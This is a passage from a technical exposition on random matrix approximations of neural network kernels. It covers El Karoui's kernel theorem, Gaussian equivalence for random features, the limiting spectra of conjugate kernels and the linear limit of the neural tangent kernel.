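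- t = tr(S)/d, the average variance of a coordinate, converges to a limit
- the coordinates of each y_i are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero, variance one and a finite absolute moment of order 4 + ε for some ε > 0
- f has three continuous derivatives near zero and one near the limit of t.

Then ‖M − L‖ tends to zero in probability, where

L = (f(0) + f″(0) tr(S²)/(2d²)) 11ᵀ + f′(0) XXᵀ/d + (f(t) − f(0) − f′(0)t) I.

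Most of this comes from the tangent line to f at zero, as it did for H, except that the diagonal values ‖x_i‖²/d are now close to t instead of 1. The new part is a rank-one matrix that comes from the squared terms. Each of its entries is f″(0)/2 times tr(S²)/d², the average of (⟨x_i,x_j⟩/d)².

For uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance, S = I and t = 1. With f = H, the kernel function of the random features model, the Taylor coefficients of H give

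L = (μ_0² + μ_2²/d) 11ᵀ + μ_1² XXᵀ/d + μ_*² I,

the same formula as for U, with the inputs in place of the weights.

The conditions on f are local because f acts only on numbers near zero or near t. The moment condition ensures that this holds for all n² pairs at once. Coordinates with heavier tails could produce a few large inner products, and a single large entry makes the operator norm large. With 4 + ε moments, El Karoui can truncate every coordinate at d^(1/2−δ), for some small δ > 0, without changing the data matrix once d is large. Recentring the truncated coordinates changes the matrices by a vanishing amount.

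The trace argument then works as it does on the sphere. The terms with four different indices again contribute order 1/d², and those with three contribute order 1/d. The fourth powers are more sensitive to large coordinates, and the bound on their total is only of order d^(−4δ), so convergence could be slow for heavy-tailed inputs. This bound is the only step that needs the form x_i = S^(1/2) y_i.

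El Karoui bounds the operator norm of the third-order remainder directly, rather than through the Frobenius norm. Each entry of this remainder is a squared overlap multiplied by a bounded derivative and one further overlap. The squared overlaps form a matrix with non-negative entries and bounded operator norm. Multiplying the entries of a non-negative matrix by factors no larger than η in absolute value gives a matrix whose operator norm is at most η times that of the original. Since the largest overlap tends to zero, the operator norm of the remainder does too.

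For Gaussian inputs with covariance S, Kaushik and colleagues show that if S has largest eigenvalue one and tr(S) is comparable to n, the error in El Karoui's approximation is of order 1/√tr(S), up to logarithmic factors. For S = I, this is 1/√d.

### When the inputs differ in length

The expected kernel matrix K of a network is a function of the inner products alone only if all inputs have the same length. A longer input spreads the values ⟨w,x_i⟩ more widely, which can change the average output of the neurons. To see the effect, take weights with independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d and write r_i = ‖x_i‖/√d. The variable ⟨w,x_i⟩ then has standard deviation r_i. Expanding σ(r_i z) in Hermite polynomials instead of σ(z) gives

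K_ij = Σ_k μ_k(r_i) μ_k(r_j) c_ij^k, with μ_k(r) = E[σ(rG)h_k(G)],

where c_ij is the cosine of the angle between x_i and x_j.

The constant term is the rank-one matrix mmᵀ, where m_i = E[σ(r_iG)] is the average output of a neuron at x_i. For a smooth σ, the derivative of E[σ(rG)] at r = 1 is E[Gσ′(G)]. Integration by parts turns this into E[(G² − 1)σ(G)] = √2 μ_2, and this last form also gives the derivative for ReLU. Let ψ_i = ‖x_i‖²/d − 1 be the relative deviation of the squared length. Since r_i − 1 ≈ ψ_i/2,

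m_i ≈ μ_0 + μ_2 ψ_i/√2,

and therefore

mmᵀ ≈ μ_0² 11ᵀ + (μ_0μ_2/√2)(1ψᵀ + ψ1ᵀ) + (μ_2²/2) ψψᵀ.

For Gaussian inputs, ψ_i has standard deviation √(2/d), and the operator norms of the three pieces are about μ_0² n, |μ_0μ_2| n/√d and μ_2² n/d. With ReLU and n = d = 1000, they are 159, 3.6 and 0.08. If μ_0 is not zero, terms in ψ_i² add pieces of bounded norm, but all of them belong to the single rank-one matrix mmᵀ. For ReLU, m_i is exactly μ_0 r_i, so variation in the input lengths only turns m away from the direction of the vector of ones.

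Differences in length have a vanishing effect on the linear term. They multiply XXᵀ/d on both sides by a diagonal matrix with entries μ_1(r_i)/r_i, which all approach μ_1 because max_i |ψ_i| tends to zero. Hu and Lu treat weight vectors of varying length in U the same way, as does *Lower Bounds on the Generalization Error of Nonlinear Learning Models* (2021). The quadratic term still contributes (μ_2²/d)11ᵀ.

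The quadratic activation σ = h_2 allows an exact check. A direct calculation gives

K_ij = ψ_iψ_j/2 + (⟨x_i,x_j⟩/d)².

For Gaussian inputs with n = d, the matrices ψψᵀ/2 and 11ᵀ/d both have norm close to one, and their directions are nearly orthogonal. K therefore has two eigenvalues near 2, while the others are near 1. Both larger eigenvalues come from the quadratic part of the activation, so a formula with only a linear term and an identity would miss them. The eigenvector ψ also encodes the lengths of the inputs.

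El Karoui finds the same vectors in kernels that depend on distance, such as the Gaussian kernel. The squared distance between two inputs includes both squared lengths, so the approximation to f(‖x_i − x_j‖²/d) contains 1ψᵀ + ψ1ᵀ and ψψᵀ. The theorem for distance kernels requires 5 + ε moments instead of 4 + ε. The outliers that Fan and Montanari found for a non-zero quadratic coefficient also come from a multiple of 1ψᵀ + ψ1ᵀ.

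Several changes to the model remove or shrink the finite-rank terms. The table assumes Gaussian inputs, apart from any rescaling, and Gaussian weights.

| Change | Finite-rank part that remains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| None | mmᵀ + (μ_2²/d) 11ᵀ | order n if μ_0 ≠ 0 |
| Subtract μ_0 from the activation | (μ_2²/2) ψψᵀ + (μ_2²/d) 11ᵀ | order one |
| Rescale every input to length √d | (μ_0² + μ_2²/d) 11ᵀ | order n if μ_0 ≠ 0 |
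| Subtract μ_0 and rescale the inputs | (μ_2²/d) 11ᵀ | order one |
| Use an odd activation | none | zero |

An odd activation works best because its quadratic coefficient is zero and its average output is zero for inputs of any length. With other activations, one can treat the direction 1 separately. Hu and Lu suggest subtracting the mean μ_0 from each feature, solving the training problem with the sum of the output weights held fixed, and then minimising over that sum. They leave open a proof that the Gaussian equivalence holds uniformly over all values of the sum.

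These remedies rely on the weight directions being independent and evenly spread. When the weights share a strong common direction, the quadratic part can leave a different rank-one term. In *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (2026), pretrained weights contain such a direction, which creates a large linear spike. Removing the spike leaves an order-one term that depends on the squared projections of the inputs onto that direction. The approximation also fails when the inputs are far from orthogonal.

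### What closeness in operator norm guarantees

The eigenvalue bound mentioned earlier is Weyl's inequality. If M and L differ by ε in operator norm, their j-th largest eigenvalues differ by at most ε for every j, so the bound covers isolated eigenvalues as well as the bulk. For ReLU with N = d = 1000, the approximation to U has one eigenvalue near 160 and the rest between about 0.09 and 1.09. Each of U's thousand eigenvalues is within about 0.007 of the corresponding eigenvalue of the approximation. The approximation must include (μ_2²/d)11ᵀ to be this accurate, because that term has norm 0.08.

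El Karoui notes that when a gap separates a group of eigenvalues from the rest, the angle between the corresponding eigenspaces of M and L tends to zero. This angle is at most of the order of the error divided by the gap, so the ReLU eigenvector near the vector of ones is very stable. Inside the bulk, about a thousand eigenvalues lie in an interval of length one, so neighbours are typically 0.001 apart, and an error of 0.007 can mix their eigenvectors completely. The approximation therefore describes the space spanned by a group of eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are well separated from the rest, but not each eigenvector in a dense part of the spectrum.

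Ridge regression avoids this difficulty, because it depends on the matrix through a regularised inverse. For a ridge penalty η > 0, the identity

(M + ηI)⁻¹ − (L + ηI)⁻¹ = (M + ηI)⁻¹ (L − M) (L + ηI)⁻¹

bounds the difference by ε/η² when M and L are positive semidefinite. The bound is useless at η = 0, but a nonlinear kernel brings its own regularisation. Bartlett and colleagues show that, with very high probability, the error is at most n^(−c) for some c > 0 and the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above a positive constant. The inverses are then close without any added penalty, so the argument also covers minimum-norm interpolation with K.

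For ReLU, Gaussian weights, n = d = 1000 and inputs of length √d, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.09, so the inverse has norm about 11. Replacing K by its approximation changes the inverse by at most about 8 per cent of that norm. An activation with a smaller nonlinear part would have a smaller identity coefficient, which by itself would make the inverse more sensitive to errors.

Closeness of the entries guarantees none of this. Even the largest off-diagonal overlap tends to zero as d grows, so entry by entry WWᵀ converges to the identity. Someone who relied on the entries alone would also replace the linear term with its diagonal and conclude that

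U ≈ μ_0² 11ᵀ + (μ_1² + μ_*²) I.

For N = d, the eigenvalues of WWᵀ spread from 0 to 4, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law for large random Gram matrices, whereas those of the identity all equal 1. If WWᵀ were replaced by the identity, the neurons would be uncorrelated apart from their means, and the linear function in the network's output would look like noise along with everything else. The linear term has to be kept because a thousand overlaps of size 0.03 in each row add up to a significant contribution in operator norm, while the same number of centred squares of size 0.001 is negligible.

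## Feature matrices with as many neurons as samples

The feature covariance U and the expected kernel matrix K both approach the linear form in operator norm, but the fit to the training data depends on the empirical conjugate kernel K_N = σ(XWᵀ)σ(XWᵀ)ᵀ/N, where σ acts on each entry of the n×N matrix XWᵀ. When N is comparable to n, each entry of K_N − K tends to zero, but the operator norm of the matrix does not.

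### Noise from a finite number of neurons

The cubic activation σ = h_3 isolates the effect because its expected kernel has no linear part. For inputs of length √d and weights with independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d, the expected kernel is K_ij = (⟨x_i,x_j⟩/d)³. The off-diagonal part of K tends to zero in operator norm, so K tends to the identity.

The eigenvalues of K_N are far more spread out than those of K. *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices* (Benigni and Péché, 2019) shows that when inputs and weights have independent entries and the activation has mean zero and no linear part, the eigenvalues of K_N follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, as they would if the features were pure noise. For h_3 the law is supported on the interval from (1 − √(n/N))² to (1 + √(n/N))², which runs from 0 to 4 when N = n. *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel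 of Single-Layered Neural Networks* (Benigni and Péché, 2022) proves that for activations without a quadratic part, the largest eigenvalue converges to the upper end of the bulk. For h_3 with N = n, the operator norm of K_N − K therefore tends to 3.

Each entry of K_N averages N products of neuron outputs, so its random error is about 1/√N, or 0.03 for N = 1000. These errors have nearly independent signs, so the gap, a symmetric n×n matrix of such errors, has operator norm about 2√n/√N. The centred squares in the expansion of U also cancel like random signs, but their entries are only about 1/d, roughly thirty times smaller, so they vanish while these errors do not.

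| N/n | Range of eigenvalues of K_N for σ = h_3 | Limit of ‖K_N − K‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 1000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.06 |

Convergence in operator norm thus requires N/n to tend to infinity, and it is slow, since an error of 0.1 requires about 400 neurons per sample. In *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices*, Wang and Zhu (2021) proved an error of order √(n/N) for Gaussian weights, nearly orthogonal inputs and a class of activations with bounded slope that includes centred versions of ReLU and tanh. They also showed that the eigenvalue distribution of √(N/n)(K_N − K) converges to a deformed semicircle, so the rate cannot be improved in general. When N/n tends to infinity, random features regression has the same limiting errors as kernel regression with K.

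Similarly, the estimate of U from n samples, σ(XWᵀ)ᵀσ(XWᵀ)/n, approaches U in operator norm only when n is much larger than N. Its non-zero eigenvalues are those of K_N multiplied by N/n.

### A linear map plus independent noise

In the proportional limit, a different replacement works, and it applies to the feature matrix before anyone multiplies it by its transpose:

σ(XWᵀ) ≈ μ_0 11ᵀ + μ_1 XWᵀ + μ_* Z.

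Here 11ᵀ is the n×N matrix of ones, and Z is an n×N matrix of independent standard Gaussians, independent of X and W. Replacing the feature matrix with the right-hand side is called Gaussian equivalence. The right-hand side has one column for each of the N neurons, so its kernel matrix has rank at most N, and its eigenvalues spread out in the same way as those of K_N. For h_3 the right-hand side reduces to Z, which immediately gives the Marchenko–Pastur law.

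The formula agrees with the averaged matrices. Multiplying the right-hand side by its transpose, dividing by N, and averaging over W and Z gives μ_0² 11ᵀ + μ_1² XXᵀ/d + μ_*² I, which is the approximation to K without its smaller rank-one terms. Averaging over the inputs and Z instead gives the approximation to U.

The sign ≈ has a weaker meaning here than it had for U and K. The two sides are not close entry by entry, and their difference does not have small operator norm relative to the matrices themselves. Z is a fresh random draw, so it cannot match the true nonlinear remainder

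R = σ(XWᵀ) − μ_0 11ᵀ − μ_1 XWᵀ

in any particular entry. What the two sides share is a set of large-scale quantities, such as the distribution of their singular values or the error of a model that someone fits to them.

### Why the remainder acts like independent noise

Each entry R_ir of the remainder is an exact function of ⟨w_r,x_i⟩, so the linear part determines the remainder. The Hermite expansion makes the two uncorrelated, but they are still dependent, so R does not look like independent noise at first sight. R is also not Gaussian. For h_3, the average fourth power of an entry is 93, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable of the same variance. *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features* (Kanazawa, 2026) gives a similar example with a complex activation, whose remainder has an average fourth power 22 times the Gaussian value.

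Neither fact matters for the spectrum, and the mean squared eigenvalue already shows why. Suppose that R_ir = h_k(⟨w_r,x_i⟩) for a single degree k. The mean squared eigenvalue of RRᵀ/N is

(1/(nN²)) Σ R_ir R_jr R_jt R_it,

with the sum over samples i and j and neurons r and t. Each term follows a closed loop from sample i to neuron r, on to sample j, then to neuron t and back to i. There are four kinds of loop.

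- If i = j but r ≠ t, the term is a product of two squares with mean near one. There are about nN² such terms, and they contribute 1.
- If r = t but i ≠ j, the same reasoning gives n/N.
- If i = j and r = t, the term is a fourth power. There are only nN of these, so for h_3 they contribute 93/N, or 0.09 for N = 1000.
- If all four indices differ, averaging over w_r gives q^k, where q = ⟨x_i,x_j⟩/d, and averaging over w_t gives another q^k. The mean of q^(2k) is of order d^(−k), so these loops contribute an amount of order n/d^k.

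Independent Gaussian noise has the same contributions 1 and n/N and a vanishing contribution from fourth powers, but its loops with four different indices contribute nothing. Dependence between entries could appear only in those loops. Degree-one loops contribute about n/d, which stays fixed in the proportional limit, so the linear part cannot be treated as noise. Degree-two loops contribute about 3n/d², or 0.003 for n = d = 1000, and degree-three loops contribute about 0.00002. Loops average to zero when a neuron's two factors have different degrees.

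Benigni and Péché do the calculation for every power of the matrix. Longer loops can touch themselves in many ways, but only the patterns in which every edge belongs to exactly one cycle contribute in the limit. A cycle of two edges contributes E[σ(G)²], and a longer cycle contributes a factor μ_1 for each of its edges. For an activation with mean zero, the limiting spectrum therefore depends on σ only through μ_1² and μ_*².

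### The limiting spectrum

Pennington and Worah first computed this spectrum in 2017, for Gaussian inputs and weights. Let m be the average of 1/(s − z) over the eigenvalues s of K_N, and let m̃ be the same average for the N×N matrix σ(XWᵀ)ᵀσ(XWᵀ)/N. The two matrices share their non-zero eigenvalues, so m̃ = (n/N)m − (1 − n/N)/z. In this notation, the equation that Benigni and Péché restate and extend is

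−1/(zm) = 1 + μ_*² m̃ + μ_1² m̃/(1 − (n/d) μ_1² z m m̃).

Clearing the fraction gives a quartic equation in m. It becomes cubic for a linear activation (μ_* = 0) and quadratic when μ_1 = 0, in which case its solution gives the Marchenko–Pastur law. Benigni and Péché extended the result to independent entries with tails that decay slightly faster than exponentially, for analytic activations whose derivatives do not grow too fast. These activations include tanh and the sigmoid but not ReLU, which has a kink.

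Pennington and Worah conjectured that activations with μ_1 = 0 could speed up training because they keep the eigenvalues from spreading further as signals pass through many layers. Benigni and Péché proved the spectral part of this conjecture for bounded analytic activations, showing that the Marchenko–Pastur law persists at every layer. However, a well-behaved spectrum does not guarantee useful features. For example, h_3 has such a spectrum, but its random features cannot predict any part of a linear target.

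*A note on the Pennington-Worah distribution* (Péché, 2019) identifies the solution of the quartic equation as the spectrum of the signal-plus-noise matrix μ_1 XWᵀ + μ_* Z. This is the spectral version of the replacement above. *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices* (2024) finds the same decomposition, with an explicit additional matrix of rank two, for a generalised version of the model.

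Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, took another route. They fix the inputs, draw only the weights at random, and assume that the activation is Lipschitz, which means that its slope is bounded. For a ridge penalty η > 0, their theorem says that the average of (K_N + ηI)⁻¹ is close in operator norm to

(K/(1 + κ) + ηI)⁻¹, where κ = (1/N) tr[K(K/(1 + κ) + ηI)⁻¹].

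The error is at most of order N^(−1/2+ε) for any ε > 0. So although K_N is far from K, the average of its regularised inverse depends only on K and N, up to this error. We can then replace K with its linear form, because changing K by a matrix of small operator norm changes the formula very little.

The number κ measures the effect of finite width. The approximating matrix equals (1 + κ)(K + (1 + κ)ηI)⁻¹, so on average the finite network behaves like the infinitely wide one with its ridge penalty multiplied by 1 + κ. For K = I, N = n and η = 0.1, κ is about 2.7 and the penalty rises to 0.37. As N/n grows, κ tends to zero.

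With fixed inputs, K can depend on more than the mean and variance of the weights. Louart and colleagues give examples in which an unsuitable weight distribution or activation leaves the network unable to separate simple Gaussian mixtures. Benigni and Péché find the same limiting spectrum for all the weight distributions they allow. The two results are consistent because Benigni and Péché also assume that the inputs have independent entries, which makes every ⟨w_r,x_i⟩ nearly Gaussian.

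### Isolated eigenvalues

For activations with a quadratic part, Benigni and Péché show that the largest eigenvalue of K_N behaves like that of the signal-plus-noise matrix with an extra rank-two term. This term comes from the variation in vector lengths, which also produced outliers in K. Let ψ_i be the relative deviation of ‖x_i‖² from d, as before, and ω_r the relative deviation of ‖w_r‖² from one. Averaged over directions, h_2(⟨w_r,x_i⟩) is about (ψ_i + ω_r)/√2, so the feature matrix contains the rank-two term μ_2(ψ1ᵀ + 1ωᵀ)/√2.

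In K the corresponding eigenvalues are always visible, but in K_N the noise can hide them. For an activation with μ_0 = μ_1 = 0 and variance one, and for Gaussian inputs and weights, the strength of each part is α = μ_2² n/d. If α is larger than √(n/N), the top eigenvalue separates from the bulk and converges to

(1 + α)(n/N + α)/α.

Otherwise it stays at the edge of the bulk. For example, when σ = h_2 and N = n = d, α exactly equals the threshold and no eigenvalue leaves the bulk, although K has two eigenvalues near 2. With the same σ and N = n = 3d, the top eigenvalue moves to about 5.3, beyond the bulk edge at 4.

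The outlier's position also depends on the fourth moments of the entries, as with the outliers that Fan and Montanari found. Benigni and Péché simulated σ = h_2 with inputs whose coordinates were all 1 or −1. When the weights were also 1 or −1, there was no outlier. As the weights became Gaussian, one eigenvalue moved steadily away from the bulk. Benigni and Péché do not expect the equivalence with their linear model to extend to the matching eigenvector.

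### Complex activations

Kanazawa extended the spectral result to complex numbers. Applications in acoustics, optics and wireless communication use networks with complex inputs and weights, and their activations often treat a number h and its conjugate h̄ differently. A linear approximation then has two slopes. If H is the complex counterpart of XWᵀ, the replacement is

f(H) ≈ μ 11ᵀ + c_1 H + c_2 H̄ + Z,

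where c_1 and c_2 are the average derivatives of the activation f with respect to h and h̄. The Gaussian noise Z may be "improper", which means that its distribution changes when one rotates the complex plane.

Applying ReLU separately to the real and imaginary parts gives c_1 = 1/2 and c_2 = 0, so this common choice needs only one slope. If the activation is even in h, both slopes are zero and only the noise remains. Kanazawa proves that the expected eigenvalue distributions agree in the proportional limit when the entries of H are proper, and conjectures the same for improper inputs and for training and test errors.

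### From spectra to fitted predictors

Feature matrices with the same eigenvalue distribution can still give different errors. Even in ridge regression, the mean squared training error depends on how the labels line up with the eigenvectors of K_N, since it equals nλ² yᵀ(K_N + nλI)⁻²y. For other losses, such as the logistic loss in classification, the error has no explicit formula in terms of K_N. It depends on the solution of an optimisation problem involving the features, so a proof has to compare the solutions for different feature matrices.

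Gaussian equivalence for errors combines two replacements. The first replaces the nonlinear feature vectors with Gaussian vectors that have the same covariance U. The second replaces U with its linear form μ_1² WWᵀ + μ_*² I, and the operator-norm bound justifies this step. If x is Gaussian and z is independent Gaussian noise, then μ_1 Wx + μ_* z is a Gaussian vector with this linear-form covariance. Its covariance with ⟨u,x⟩ is μ_1 Wu, exactly as for the true features.

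Hu and Lu prove this equivalence for labels that depend on one direction of the input, y = θ(⟨u,x⟩). The inputs and weights are Gaussian, and the activation is odd with three bounded derivatives. Training minimises

Σ_t ℓ(f(x_t); y_t) + Σ_j h(a_j),

where the loss ℓ is convex and smooth and the penalty h is strongly convex. The ridge penalty satisfies this condition.

The proof begins with a central limit theorem. If the output weights a do not depend on the input x, the network's output Σ a_iσ(⟨w_i,x⟩)/√N and the projection ⟨u,x⟩ are nearly jointly Gaussian, with the same covariance as in the linear model. The error is of order 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, if no output weight is too large. This condition is essential because if a single neuron carried all the weight, a tanh network's output would be a multiple of tanh(⟨w_1,x⟩), which is bounded and so cannot be Gaussian. Goldt and co-authors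 had earlier proved a theorem of this kind without requiring an odd activation. Hu and Lu give a new proof by Stein's method, which measures how nearly a variable G satisfies E[ψ′(G)] = E[Gψ(G)], an identity that characterises the standard Gaussian.

The theorem does not apply directly to a fitted network, because the fitted weights depend on the training inputs. Hu and Lu plotted the fitted outputs on the training set for a tanh network with d = 600, N = 900 and n = 1800. The outputs were visibly non-Gaussian, and increasingly so as the ridge penalty shrank.

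Hu and Lu connect the linear Gaussian and nonlinear feature models by a chain of n + 1 training problems. The k-th problem uses linear Gaussian features for the first k samples and the true nonlinear features for the rest, so neighbouring problems differ in one sample. With each swap, the objective divided by N changes by about 1/N, so n swaps could change it by order one. But Hu and Lu show that the expected change per swap is at most of order N^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors, which makes the total of order 1/√N.

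**Leaving one sample out.** The smaller bound comes from comparing both neighbours with the problem that omits sample k altogether. The solution of that problem is independent of sample k, so the central limit theorem applies to its prediction s for that sample. Hu and Lu then approximate the rest of the objective by a quadratic function near the solution. Adding the sample back raises the minimum by about

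min over v of [ℓ(v; y_k) + (s − v)²/(2g)],

where g measures how easily the fit can move its prediction for sample k. The features of the sample enter only through s and g. Both models have nearly the same g, and the pair (s, ⟨u,x_k⟩) has nearly the same distribution in both, so the expected changes almost cancel.

For the squared loss (v − y_k)²/2, the minimum is (s − y_k)²/(2(1 + g)), at v = (s + g y_k)/(1 + g). The fitted value v therefore lies between the prediction s and the training label y_k. A weaker penalty makes g larger, which moves the fitted value closer to the label. The histograms are non-Gaussian because the fitted value combines s, which is nearly Gaussian, with the label.

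The hardest part of the proof is showing that no output weight in the fitted network becomes large. Strong convexity helps throughout because it limits how far the solution can move when one sample changes.

**From training error to test error.** The chain of swaps shows only that the minimum of the training objective is the same in both models. To get the test error, Hu and Lu add two small terms to the objective, τ_1 aᵀ(μ_1² WWᵀ + μ_*² I)a and a multiple of τ_2 μ_1⟨u,Wᵀa⟩. The derivative of the minimum with respect to τ_1 gives the mean square ρ of the output on new data, and its derivative with respect to τ_2 gives the correlation π between the output and ⟨u,x⟩. Since the minima agree for all small τ_1 and τ_2, so do ρ and π. These two numbers determine the test error, which is 1 − 2π + ρ for a linear target ⟨u,x⟩ and the squared loss.

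This step requires the limit of the perturbed minimum to exist and be differentiable at zero. We need to check these conditions only for the Gaussian model, where other tools are available.

### Losses that are not convex

In *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Saeed and Montanari (2022) remove the convexity assumption. A non-convex objective can have several distant minima with nearly equal values, so changing one sample could make the solution jump from one to another. Their proof therefore bounds the change in the minimum value without tracking the solution. It interpolates between the two kinds of features, taking cos(t) times the Gaussian features plus sin(t) times the non-Gaussian ones as t goes from 0 to π/2, and replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation whose derivative in t they can control.

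The theorem applies to general feature vectors, as long as the training problem has a minimiser among weights for which the output is nearly Gaussian. For random features, this means that no neuron dominates. Saeed and Montanari show with an example that some such condition is necessary. In their example, every coordinate of the feature vector is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a unit weight vector a is chosen to make |⟨a,x⟩| as close to 1 as possible on all the samples. Putting all the weight on one coordinate makes it exactly 1 on every sample. With Gaussian features of the same covariance and enough samples per feature, the minimum deviation from 1 stays above a positive constant.

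Equality of test errors again requires further conditions. One sufficient condition is a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty. Another is that, in the Gaussian model, every near-minimiser of the training objective has nearly the same test error. When networks can fit noisy training data exactly, many weight vectors reach zero training error, and Saeed and Montanari compare the smallest or largest test error among the near-perfect fits across the two models. Their result for this case does not give the test error of the solution that gradient descent finds.

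They also tested a non-convex problem numerically, with 200 samples in 100 dimensions, tanh features and a second tanh applied to the output. Over a range of widths, the training and test errors were close to those for Gaussian features with the same covariance. Training error differed from test error in both models, so the match between models does not come from having enough data to make training and test errors coincide. Their theorems also cover neural tangent features, for which no such result existed before, even with convex losses.

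### Three meanings of Gaussian equivalence

Papers use the same name for statements about spectra, about the joint distribution of a few outputs, and about training and test errors. The table lists the theorems' assumptions.

| Quantity that agrees | Proved by | Inputs and weights | Activation and training problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue distribution | Benigni and Péché | independent entries with light tails | analytic activation |
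| Largest eigenvalue, with a rank-two correction | Benigni and Péché | the same, with zero third moments | analytic activation with mean zero |
| Output and a projection of the input | Goldt and co-authors; Hu and Lu | Gaussian inputs, nearly orthogonal weights | fixed output weights, none of them dominant |
| Training error | Hu and Lu | Gaussian | smooth odd activation, convex loss, strongly convex penalty |
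| Training error | Saeed and Montanari | features with sub-Gaussian projections | non-convex losses allowed, minimiser without dominant neurons |
| Test error | Hu and Lu; Saeed and Montanari | as for the training error | further conditions on the Gaussian model |

Goldt and co-authors gave heuristic arguments and simulations for the errors, and later theorems proved much of what that evidence suggested. Mei and Montanari proved the ridge regression case separately, using the explicit formula for the solution and without needing an odd activation.

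These theorems all assume that n, N and d grow proportionally and that the first layer is independent of the training data. Kanazawa notes that heavy-tailed matrices behave differently.

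## The neural tangent kernel matrix

When training adjusts only the output weights, the empirical conjugate kernel K_N determines the fit, and K_N stays far from its expected value K until neurons greatly outnumber samples. In lazy training of both layers, the tangent kernel determines the fit instead. It adds to K_N a second matrix that comes from the first-layer weights, and this second matrix does approach a linear form in operator norm when N, n and d are comparable.

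### One kernel for each layer

Take the network f(x) = (1/√N) Σ a_i σ(⟨w_i,x⟩) with every a_i equal to 1 or −1. Write w_i = v_i/√d, so that the coordinates of v_i have typical size one, like the output weights, and let training adjust the a_i and the v_i. The derivative of f with respect to a_i is σ(⟨w_i,x⟩)/√N. The derivative with respect to v_i is the vector a_i σ′(⟨w_i,x⟩)x/√(Nd). Taking inner products of these derivatives at pairs of training inputs gives the tangent kernel matrix at the start of training:

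T_N = K_N + F_N, with F_N = [σ′(XWᵀ)σ′(XWᵀ)ᵀ/N] ∘ (XXᵀ/d).

The symbol ∘ is entrywise multiplication. K_N is the second-layer part of the kernel, and F_N is the first-layer part. The signs of the output weights don't affect the kernel because a_i² = 1.

### The linear limit of the first-layer part

Let F be the average of F_N over random weights. For Gaussian weights of variance 1/d and inputs of length √d, its entries depend only on q = ⟨x_i,x_j⟩/d, and they follow from the series H(q) = Σ μ_k² q^k for K. Since the derivative of h_{k+1} is √(k+1) h_k, the Hermite coefficients of σ′ are √(k+1) μ_{k+1}. The average of σ′(⟨w,x_i⟩)σ′(⟨w,x_j⟩) is therefore Σ (k+1)μ_{k+1}² q^k, which is H′(q), and multiplying by q gives

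F_ij = qH′(q) = μ_1² q + 2μ_2² q² + 3μ_3² q³ + …

This is the series for K with each coefficient multiplied by its degree. The rest of the argument carries over from U and K. With G a standard Gaussian variable, the result is

F ≈ μ_1² XXᵀ/d + (E[σ′(G)²] − μ_1²) I + (E[Gσ′(G)]²/d) 11ᵀ.

Because μ_1 is also the average of σ′(G), the identity coefficient is the variance of σ′(G). The rank-one coefficient equals 2μ_2²/d. For inputs uniform on the sphere of radius √d, *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Zhong, 2020) bounds the error of this approximation by √n/d, up to logarithmic factors. In the proportional limit, this bound falls like 1/√d, up to the same factors.

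The factor q removes the constant term, so F has no eigenvalue of order n. For ReLU with n = d = 1000, the constant term of K has norm 159, while the rank-one term of F has norm 0.16. Differences in input length also affect F less than K. They change the neurons' average output, which adds rank-one terms to K, but in F they only rescale the rows and columns of XXᵀ/d by factors close to one.

### ReLU and other activations

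The derivative of ReLU is a step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Its mean is 1/2 and its mean square is also 1/2, so the linear coefficient is 1/4 and the identity coefficient is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The full kernel has the closed form

F_ij = q/4 + q arcsin(q)/(2π).

At q = 0.03 the linear term is 0.0075 and everything else adds 0.00014. At q = 1 both terms equal 0.25.

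The identity term acts as a ridge penalty. Its strength relative to XXᵀ/d, called the implicit ridge γ, is the identity coefficient divided by the linear coefficient. For the first-layer part of the ReLU kernel, γ = 1. For both layers together, the linear coefficient is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the identity coefficient is 0.091 + 0.25 ≈ 0.34, so γ ≈ 0.68.

| Activation | γ, second layer only | Linear coefficient of F | Identity coefficient of F | γ, first layer only | γ, both layers |
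|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.36 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| erf | 0.09 | 0.424 | 0.145 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| tanh | 0.07 | 0.367 | 0.098 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Training the first layer raises γ for every nonlinear activation, because the degree-k term has weight k in F but weight 1 in K. An explicit penalty raises γ further. If the fit minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the squared norm of the change in the first-layer weights, Montanari and Zhong obtain γ = (λ + Var σ′(G))/μ_1².

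The figures for both layers assume equal step sizes. If the first layer's step size is s times that of the second, the kernel becomes K_N + sF_N. For ReLU, γ rises from 0.36 at s = 0 towards 1 as s grows. Training unit-length vectors w_i directly, instead of the v_i, amounts to s = d, so γ is close to 1. Montanari and Zhong analyse only the first-layer part because, they argue, the Nd first-layer weights far outnumber the N output weights, but the effect of the output weights also depends on the relative step size.

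### Why a comparable number of neurons is enough

F_N averages over the same N neurons as K_N, and before it is multiplied entry by entry by XXᵀ/d, its entries have random errors of the same size, about 1/√N. The multiplication scales each off-diagonal error by |q|, which is typically about 1/√d. With N = d = 1000, this reduces the errors from about 0.03 to about 0.001. Because their signs largely cancel, an n×n matrix of these errors has operator norm of order √(n/(Nd)), which is about 0.03 for n = 1000. The norm of K_N − K is of order √(n/N), which is 1 for the same values.

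The diagonal entries have q = 1, so their errors stay at about 1/√N. But the operator norm of a diagonal matrix is only its largest entry in absolute value. For ReLU, the i-th diagonal entry is the squared length of x_i divided by d, times the fraction of neurons active at x_i, which is half on average but varies by chance. With 1000 inputs and 1000 neurons, the largest error is about 0.05.

Counting parameters supports the same conclusion. K_N contains inner products of feature vectors with N coordinates, while the feature vectors used for F_N have Nd coordinates. For n = N = d = 1000, F_N uses a million features for a thousand samples.

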